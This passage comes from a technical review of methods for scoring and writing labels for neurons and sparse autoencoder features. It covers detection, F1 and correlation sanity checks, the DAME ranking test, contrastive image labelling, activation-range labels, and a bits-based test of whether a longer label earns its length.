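| F1 over the whole corpus | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Detection ranks "places and travel" first despite its very low sensitivity. F1 ranks the labels in the opposite order, but it gives a higher score to a label that does not fit 84% of the firings, so neither ranking is clearly right. The best label for this unit may be one that nobody has proposed.

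EleutherAI tried two ways to catch labels that are too broad. In the first, a model wrote ten passages from the label, and the researchers counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 labels, the passages failed to activate it, though the researchers could not tell whether the labels or the writing model caused the failures. The second replaced the random passages that do not activate the feature with passages that activate a similar one. For the "stop" feature, these might include other uses of the word. This test deliberately includes far more near misses than ordinary text does, so its result does not estimate sensitivity in the corpus.

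Larger and smaller scoring models gave different scores to the same label, so detection scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same scoring model. In the *SAEBench* version of detection, ten of the 14 sequences are random. If none of those ten activates the feature, a judge that always predicts no activation scores 0.71, so a raw score of 0.8 is only 0.09 above that baseline.

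### Sanity checks on the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by changing the concept labels. In the missing labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labeled inputs by adding the label to random inputs that lacked it. This imitates a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 in each test for over 90% of real units from image and language models. It also had to pass on simulated units that matched their concept exactly.

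The middle columns below show the arithmetic for a unit that matches its concept perfectly, with the concept present in 0.1% of inputs and a starting score of 1. The last two columns show the study's results.

| Score | Perfect unit, half the labels removed | Perfect unit, labels doubled | Real units whose score fell, labels removed | Real units whose score fell, labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
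| Specificity | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, label predicts unit | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, unit detects concept | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Average precision, label predicts unit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

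Only five scores passed: F1, IoU, average precision, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Rare concepts caused most of the failures. When the concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, the extra labels changed every score except specificity. For rarer concepts, accuracy and the AUC for predicting the unit from the label hardly changed. SAE features usually fire on far less than 10% of tokens, so these two scores are least informative for the units researchers most often label.

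Pearson correlation passed with uniform sampling but not with top-and-random sampling, where its score fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test. Spearman correlation failed both tests even with uniform sampling, because the ranks are largely determined by inputs where the concept is absent and the unit doesn't fire. It also failed with top-and-random sampling. That sample combined 25 inputs from the top 0.2% with 25 random ones, so the result does not fully apply to Bricken and colleagues' method, which also samples weaker activations.

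The failure of top-and-random sampling is consistent with the results of an earlier audit by Huang and colleagues. Oikarinen and colleagues report that the audit estimated one error rate from newly generated sentences and the other from existing text that a model had judged, then combined the two into an F1 score. Labels with very high top-and-random correlations had relatively low F1 scores.

Evaluations that generate examples of a concept have a different problem, because their negative examples usually come from an ordinary dataset and some of those contain the concept too. Penalizing every firing on the negative examples would therefore penalize some correct firings. Many such evaluations instead use a lenient score, such as the difference between the average activation on generated and ordinary inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this choice for generated data, but warn against relying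 on such scores alone because they favour labels that are too narrow.

The random changes are artificial, since errors in real labels are more systematic. The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. They also tested units with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They used each score to rate every pairing of a unit with a candidate label, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, average precision 0.84, F1 0.81, specificity alone 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

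Correlation ranked first in the known-function test, but it can be high even when a label misses most weak activations. In an earlier example, a unit fired 1,000 times at 0.5 and 100 times at 6. Suppose a label fits 98 of the strong firings and nothing else in a corpus of a million tokens. Its correlation with the activations is 0.96, because the strong firings supply most of the variance. Its F1, which counts every firing equally, is 0.16. Correlation may be the fairer score if weak firings have little effect on the network, but F1 is more relevant for a monitor that raises an alert at every firing. The output neurons in the known-function test respond to the classes they were trained on, so the test probably provides little evidence about units whose content changes with activation strength.

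### Ranking one strong, one middling and one weak example

Zhang and Wang wanted a test that covers the whole activation range but does not depend on how often a feature fires. Their example is a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of test inputs from the corpus would probably mention neither. Any label that predicts no firing on those inputs would then have perfect accuracy, even one that mentions only Socrates.

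Their Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) instead uses a ranking task. A language model writes a label from a feature's 20 strongest passages, which are then left out of the test. The researchers sort the remaining passages by activation and form high, middle and low groups of 20 each. Each question shows one passage from each group, with a token marked, and the judge must order them by activation using only the label. The score is the share of 20 questions in which the whole order is correct. Guessing would give one in six, or 17%.

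One test of DAME used 80 synthetic features with known correct labels. Each feature could activate strongly, moderately or not at all. Each had a correct label and a second label that swapped the strong and moderate cases. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A method that predicts binned activation strengths did so for 67, and methods that predict only whether the feature fires did so for at most 22.

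The design of the comparison favours DAME, because the two labels agree on which inputs activate the feature and a yes-or-no score can barely distinguish them. The experiment shows that DAME can detect errors about activation strength, but it does not test whether DAME is better at detecting false alarms or misses.

DAME can also give a low score to a label with perfect specificity. Suppose a feature fires only on Arabic script, but more strongly on some passages than on others for reasons the label "Arabic script" does not mention. All three passages in a question would fit the label equally well, so the judge would have to guess their order. The order is easy to find when a label fits the strong passage, partly fits the middle one and does not fit the weak one. DAME therefore measures how well a label predicts activation strength, and it can reward a label for not fitting weakly activating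 passages, which lowers specificity. It rarely tests for misses, because most of its passages activate the feature.

### Weighting features by dominance

DAME's other innovation concerns which features to test. Averaging over all features gives a rare feature as much influence as one that contributes to almost every token. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on input x as its share of the total activation:

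ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they accounted for more than 30%. The researchers ranked features by average dominance, divided them into quarters and tested 20 features from each quarter.

Across more than 600 SAEs, features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 65% of SAEs. The difference is statistically clear but small overall. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 for TopK SAEs. In Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the most dominant features scored slightly higher, but not significantly. The researchers suggest that the settings used for these two types left too many features active at once for dominance to be informative.

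The gap persisted in comparisons between dominant features and others that fired about as often, and when labels could be longer. When different language models wrote and judged labels for six SAEs, the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points. Its direction therefore seems more reliable than its size.

A check on synthetic data used known concepts instead of a language model. For each feature, the researchers found the concept that best matched its firings and then calculated, on new examples:

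corrected specificity = (specificity − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

A feature that fires at random with respect to the concept scores about 0, and one that fires only when the concept is present scores 1. The correction stops very common concepts from scoring well by default. It makes almost no difference for rare concepts, so "places and travel", with a prevalence of 5%, would still score 0.87 in the Eiffel Tower example. By design, the score also does not count misses. In the SAEs with 1,024 features, the dominant quarter averaged 0.085 and the rest averaged 0.104. Both averages are so low that most features in these SAEs did not track a single concept.

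The researchers also applied a yes-or-no scoring method to two SAEs in which DAME had found gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points between the dominant features and the rest. This method found almost no gap, which they take as evidence that yes-or-no scores miss the problem. But they chose these SAEs because DAME had found a gap in them, which makes a smaller gap on any second measure more likely. The two groups' labels could also differ in how well they predict how strongly a feature fires, but not in how well they predict whether it fires.

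### Scores that need no label

Some scores skip the label and measure how similar a unit's activating inputs are to one another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues convert each image to a vector with a separate image model and calculate the cosine similarity sₙₘ of every pair. They rescale the unit's activations a to run from 0 to 1 and average the similarities, giving more weight to pairs that both activate the unit strongly:

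score = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

Researchers asked people which of two sets of images looked more focused on a single concept, in 1,000 comparisons. People agreed with the score in 82.8% of them. Agreement was 57% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. In the CLIP layers they studied, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00.

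The rescaling probably exaggerates this contrast. An ordinary neuron activates to some degree on every image, so an average image gets substantial weight, which pulls the score towards the average similarity among all images. A feature that fired on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

The score also depends on the image model used to compute it. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average similarity between images in three such models. It was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, and the scores computed with each model rose in the same order. Their alternative score describes each image by the set of SAE features active on it. For up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate a given feature, they divide the number of features active on both images by the number active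 on at least one, then average the results. In 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3, this score had a rank correlation above 0.75 with Pach and colleagues' score.

Both methods give low scores to features that track one concept in many settings. A feature for the colour red might fire on buses, tomatoes and sunsets, which look different and activate different features alongside it. Both methods also examine only inputs that activate the unit, so they cannot reveal a miss, and a list of top examples has the same limitation.

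## Labels that describe more than the strongest activations

A language model that labels a unit from only its strongest activations has no evidence about the weaker ones. Researchers have tried to fix this by showing the model different examples, and by replacing the single phrase with several labels or a formula. These changes can make a label fit more of the unit's activations, but they can also make it so broad or so long that it would fit almost any unit.

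### Which examples the labeller reads

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the example passages used to label more than 500 features. In each case, the language model Llama 3.1 70B read 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a label. The passages were either those with the strongest activations, a random sample of all activating passages, or a sample spread evenly over the activation quantiles. The researchers then tested each label on 100 other passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activations, and 100 that did not. The table gives the median scores. The embedding score measures how well a small model's ratings of the similarity between label and passage separate the activating passages from the non-activating ones.

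| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random label, for comparison | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Wider sampling brings a small gain, but it does worse on the embedding score. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter labeller with an 8-billion-parameter one made a bigger difference, lowering the fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70.

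Labels written from the strongest activations were better at excluding passages that did not activate the feature, but their accuracy fell faster as activation weakened. The medians do not show this trade-off. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as the predictor, so they call this higher specificity and lower sensitivity. If the unit is treated as the detector instead, a label from the top examples has lower specificity, because it fits fewer of the inputs that activate the unit, and usually higher sensitivity, because it also matches fewer of the inputs that don't.

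Either choice of examples can produce the worse label, as two features show. For the first, the top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, with a detection score of 0.74. The random sample led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. For the second, the top examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. The random sample led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely better than a random label.

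Quantile sampling can hide a clear pattern because it includes so few strong activations. If 40 examples are spread evenly over ten quantiles, only four come from the strongest tenth. For the unit with exponentially distributed activations in the earlier example, those four would have to represent more than three quarters of the activation range.

EleutherAI also tried a mixture of 20 examples from the top 200 and 20 from the whole distribution. Overall, it found that labels written from the top examples were too narrow, and that sampling evenly produced labels that worked better on weak activations. It adds that this makes sense, since scores should rise when the examples used for labelling match those used for testing. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the test, and a test weighted towards strong activations would favour labels written from them.

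Giving the labeller more information does not necessarily improve its labels. Paulo and colleagues' median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. In EleutherAI's tests, asking the labeller to reason step by step, or showing it the tokens that the feature promotes, did not significantly improve the scores and often made the labels vaguer.

### Examples that almost activate the unit

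Wider sampling still leaves out inputs that do not activate the unit, which are needed to show that a label is too broad. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) adds such inputs to the labelling of image models. In its example, if the strongest images for a neuron that responds to cartons mostly show cats in cartons, a labeller may well write "cat". Pictures of cats without cartons, which activate the neuron weakly or not at all, would correct the mistake.

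The method starts with the images that activate the unit most, usually 30. For each, it uses CLIP embeddings to find the most similar image among those that activate the unit below its average activation. Researchers can use these pairs both to write candidate labels and to choose between them.

A vision-language model is given a grid of nine activating images and a grid of their nine contrasting partners, and generates candidate labels for concepts that appear only in the first grid. Bouanani and colleagues tried this on 200 SAE features, with three labels for each. Contrasting images raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529 out of 600. The new labels also predicted the features' activations significantly better for all but one of the vision-language models.

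To choose a label, Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) subtracts from each activating image's embedding φ⁺ the part it shares with its partner's embedding φ⁻:

v = φ⁺ − γ ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ φ⁻

The embeddings of the activating and contrasting images both have length 1, and γ sets how much of their shared part to remove from the activating image's embedding. The method adds up the results, weighted by activation, and picks the candidate label whose embedding is most similar to the sum. Suppose "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions and an activating image is 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat. Without subtraction, "cat" is the better match. If the contrasting image is pure cat, γ = 1 leaves 0.6 carton and γ = 0.5 leaves 0.6 carton + 0.4 cat, so "carton" is the better match in both cases.

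The researchers tested CSP on 200 units from each of four sources. An image generator produced images from each label, and the score is the unit's average activation on these images as a percentage of its maximum. All methods in the table used the same fixed list of class names as candidate labels.

| Units | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | CSP (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
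| ResNet-101 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 37.1 |
| TopK SAE on CLIP | 53.2 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 |
| ReLU SAE on CLIP | 33.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 34.7 |

CSP came first in every row. Some of the gaps are within the standard errors of about two points, but CSP's gains over each baseline are significant when all units are pooled. For one SAE feature, the other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP chose "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly.

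This score is higher for labels that describe the strongest activations well. Another test covers the whole range by correlating a unit's activations with another model's estimate of how well each image fits the label. On that test, Linear Explanations averaged 27.6% and CSP averaged 24.2%. CSP's activating images all come from the strongest activations, so it makes a label more exact for those without extending it to weaker ones. The contrasting images mainly guard against labels so broad that the unit doesn't respond to most of what they cover.

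Subtraction can also remove the concept itself. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar surroundings. With full subtraction (γ = 1), CSP removed so much of the animal content that it chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant". The problem was worse on skin photographs, where activating and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector only 0.28 long. Using the diagnostic classes as candidates, CSP had a correlation of 12.2%, against 21.5% for CLIP-Dissect. Half-strength subtraction with candidates written from contrasting images reached 25.3%, the best result in that test.

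### A label for each activation range

If a unit responds to different things at different strengths, a single phrase will leave some of them out. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) write a separate label for each range of activation strengths. They build on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which replaced single-concept labels with logical formulas, such as "river OR lake", fitted to the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations.

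La Rosa and colleagues group all of a neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters of similar strength, and the smallest and largest values in each cluster set the limits of a range. For each range, a program searches for the formula of three concepts, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, whose labelled image regions have the highest IoU with the places where the neuron's activation is in that range. The program quickly estimates an upper limit on each formula's IoU, which lets it skip the exact calculation for most formulas. In a test on the top activations, it calculated the exact IoU of 129 formulas per neuron on average, compared with about 39,700 for the original search.

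Their main test used the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and photographs from ADE20K with labelled objects. In the table, specificity is the share of activations in the range that fall in regions matching the formula, and sensitivity is the share of those regions where the activation is in the range.

| Range | IoU | Specificity | Sensitivity | Neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
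| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Mu and Andreas's method | 0.08 | 15% | 18% | |

IoU averages 0.15 over the five ranges, nearly double that of the older method. Most of the improvement comes from the weakest ranges, where the labels are least meaningful and a typical formula is "black OR blue OR grey". When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, every range received formulas like this, so they called them default labels, meaning labels the search returns when activations are random.

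The scores in the top row could arise by chance. If a formula covered 54% of the image area, a range covered 34%, and the two were unrelated, specificity would be 54%, sensitivity 34% and IoU 0.26. The gains in the upper three ranges are smaller, but there the method labels activations that Mu and Andreas's threshold ignores. One neuron responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

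The researchers judged by hand that about 85% of 128 neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found by looking only at the strongest activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective. An unrelated concept is also more likely to turn up in five formulas than in one. Using 10 or 15 clusters slightly lowered the scores, and fewer than 30% of the labels were new.

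*Neurons Speak in Ranges* works in the opposite direction, from a known concept to the range it occupies. Its method, NeuronLens, records a neuron's activations on all training examples of a concept and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The range assigned to the concept is

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where τ sets the width. The activations for each concept are close to a normal distribution, so τ = 1 captures about 68% of the concept's examples and τ = 2 about 95%. A wider range also takes in more of other concepts. Suppose a second, equally common concept has the same spread and a mean 2σ higher.

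| τ | Target concept in range | Second concept in range | Share of the range that is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 16% | 81% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 66% |

The researchers tested the ranges on BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using datasets of film reviews, emotions, news topics and encyclopedia categories. They tried to remove one concept from a model by suppressing the neurons most active for it, either always or only when their activations fell in the concept's range. Limiting suppression to the range reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 on Llama. General knowledge scores stayed the same or improved in most settings, and the models became only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

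The experiment supports using the ranges as targets for intervention. The ranges are less reliable as labels, because the distributions separate most clearly in the neurons most active for a concept and overlap heavily in the least active ones.

### Several concepts and weighted sums

Two unrelated concepts can activate a unit equally strongly, so the number of activation ranges need not match the number of concepts. In their prompt, Paulo and colleagues instructed the labeller to keep labels short and not to list possible interpretations. Under these instructions, the labeller has to either name one of the two concepts or write a vague summary.

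*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit several descriptions. For one neuron in the last layers of GPT-2 XL, these include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. PRISM scores each description by how strongly matching text activates the unit compared with a control dataset. A second score measures how similar the descriptions are to one another, and low similarity counts as evidence of polysemanticity. In language models, PRISM identified highly varied concepts within individual features. However, low similarity is ambiguous because a labeller would also produce unrelated descriptions for a unit that fires on random tokens. The activation score is needed to distinguish units that represent several concepts from units that represent none.

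A list of concepts does not say which ones activate the unit most strongly. Linear Explanations, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, adds a weight to each:

activation on x ≈ w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + …

Here cᵢ(x) estimates how clearly concept i is present in input x, and a regression over the whole activation range finds the weights. A label for the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to skiing at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones might be "3 × skiing + 1 × dog-like animal". This label covers both levels without setting a boundary between them. It also predicts that a dog on a ski slope should activate the neuron more strongly than either alone, which a researcher can check.

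In Bouanani and colleagues' comparison, Linear Explanations had the highest correlation with activations for all four kinds of unit, averaging 27.6% against 23.3% for SemanticLens and 23.7% for CLIP-Dissect. The test somewhat favours Linear Explanations, which trains on the same kind of graded concept estimates that the correlation uses. The comparison allowed only one label per unit, so it shows the value of fitting the whole range of activations but not of adding terms. Linear Explanations did worse than CLIP-Dissect on the skin photographs. Bouanani and colleagues attribute this to the settings used for Linear Explanations and to how rarely those features fired.

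### Whether a longer label earns its length

Any unit will look interpretable if its label can have enough parts. A labeller that reads 40 firings could describe each one and fit all 40, yet the label might not predict the next firing. Testing on new inputs catches this kind of label, but it misses labels like "black OR blue OR grey", which fits new photographs as well as old ones because those colours are so common. A longer label must therefore also score higher than a label of the same length would on a unit that detects nothing.

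La Rosa and colleagues made that second comparison with untrained networks, but they used it to recognise default labels and did not subtract its scores from the others. They also searched for formulas and scored them on the same annotated images, so the published scores do not show how well the formulas fit new images. They acknowledge that lengthening a formula can raise IoU artificially. Their method gives a neuron up to 15 terms, compared with three for Mu and Andreas's.

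Measuring a label in bits is one way to combine the two checks. Naming one concept from a list of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If m of n tokens activate a unit, recording which ones takes about n × H(m/n) bits, where H is the function from the toy neuron's loss with logarithms to base 2.

An extra clause is worth adding to a label if it shortens the record of firings on new tokens by more than the 10 bits needed to state the clause. The invented unit from the opening section fires on 500 of the 999,000 tokens that its label does not match, and recording those firings takes about 6,200 bits. Suppose a second clause matches 300 of these tokens.

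| Firings among the 300 tokens | Bits for all the tokens outside the first label | Saving | Worth 10 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4,820 | 1,380 | Yes |
| 1 | 6,202 | 1.5 | No |

A clause unrelated to the firings saves nothing on average, no matter how much of the data it covers. This is the advantage over IoU, which could give a default label a score of 0.26.

The complexity that a clause adds to a label is clear when labels come from a fixed list, but much less clear in free text. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) take a middle course in *Semantic Regexes*, describing features in a structured language so that a program can count the parts of each label. Their labels were as accurate as natural-language labels, but shorter and more consistent, which suggests that some words in ordinary labels don't improve benchmark results. The researchers also used the structure to compare the complexity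 of features across layers.

Longer labels do not always score better. The long, vague label for Paulo and colleagues' food feature did hardly better than chance. They think shorter labels are generally more useful and plan to include length in future scores, but their current scores ignore it. Bouanani and colleagues' contrasting images made labels slightly longer, from 10.7 to 13.1 characters on average. Length probably doesn't explain the improvement from these images, since the prompt limited every label to four words and the researchers scored the labels on held-out images.

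Labels that a system revises repeatedly need the same check. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing labels for a unit, tests them on prompts written for the purpose and refines them. Its labels were better than those written in one attempt, both for Gemma-2 models and for neurons in transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Targeted prompts can catch a label that merely lists old examples. They can also catch an overbroad label if some of the prompts fit the label but should leave the unit inactive. But each round of revision can also add an exception or a clause, so a fair comparison with one-attempt labels would use prompts that the agent had not seen and labels of equal length.
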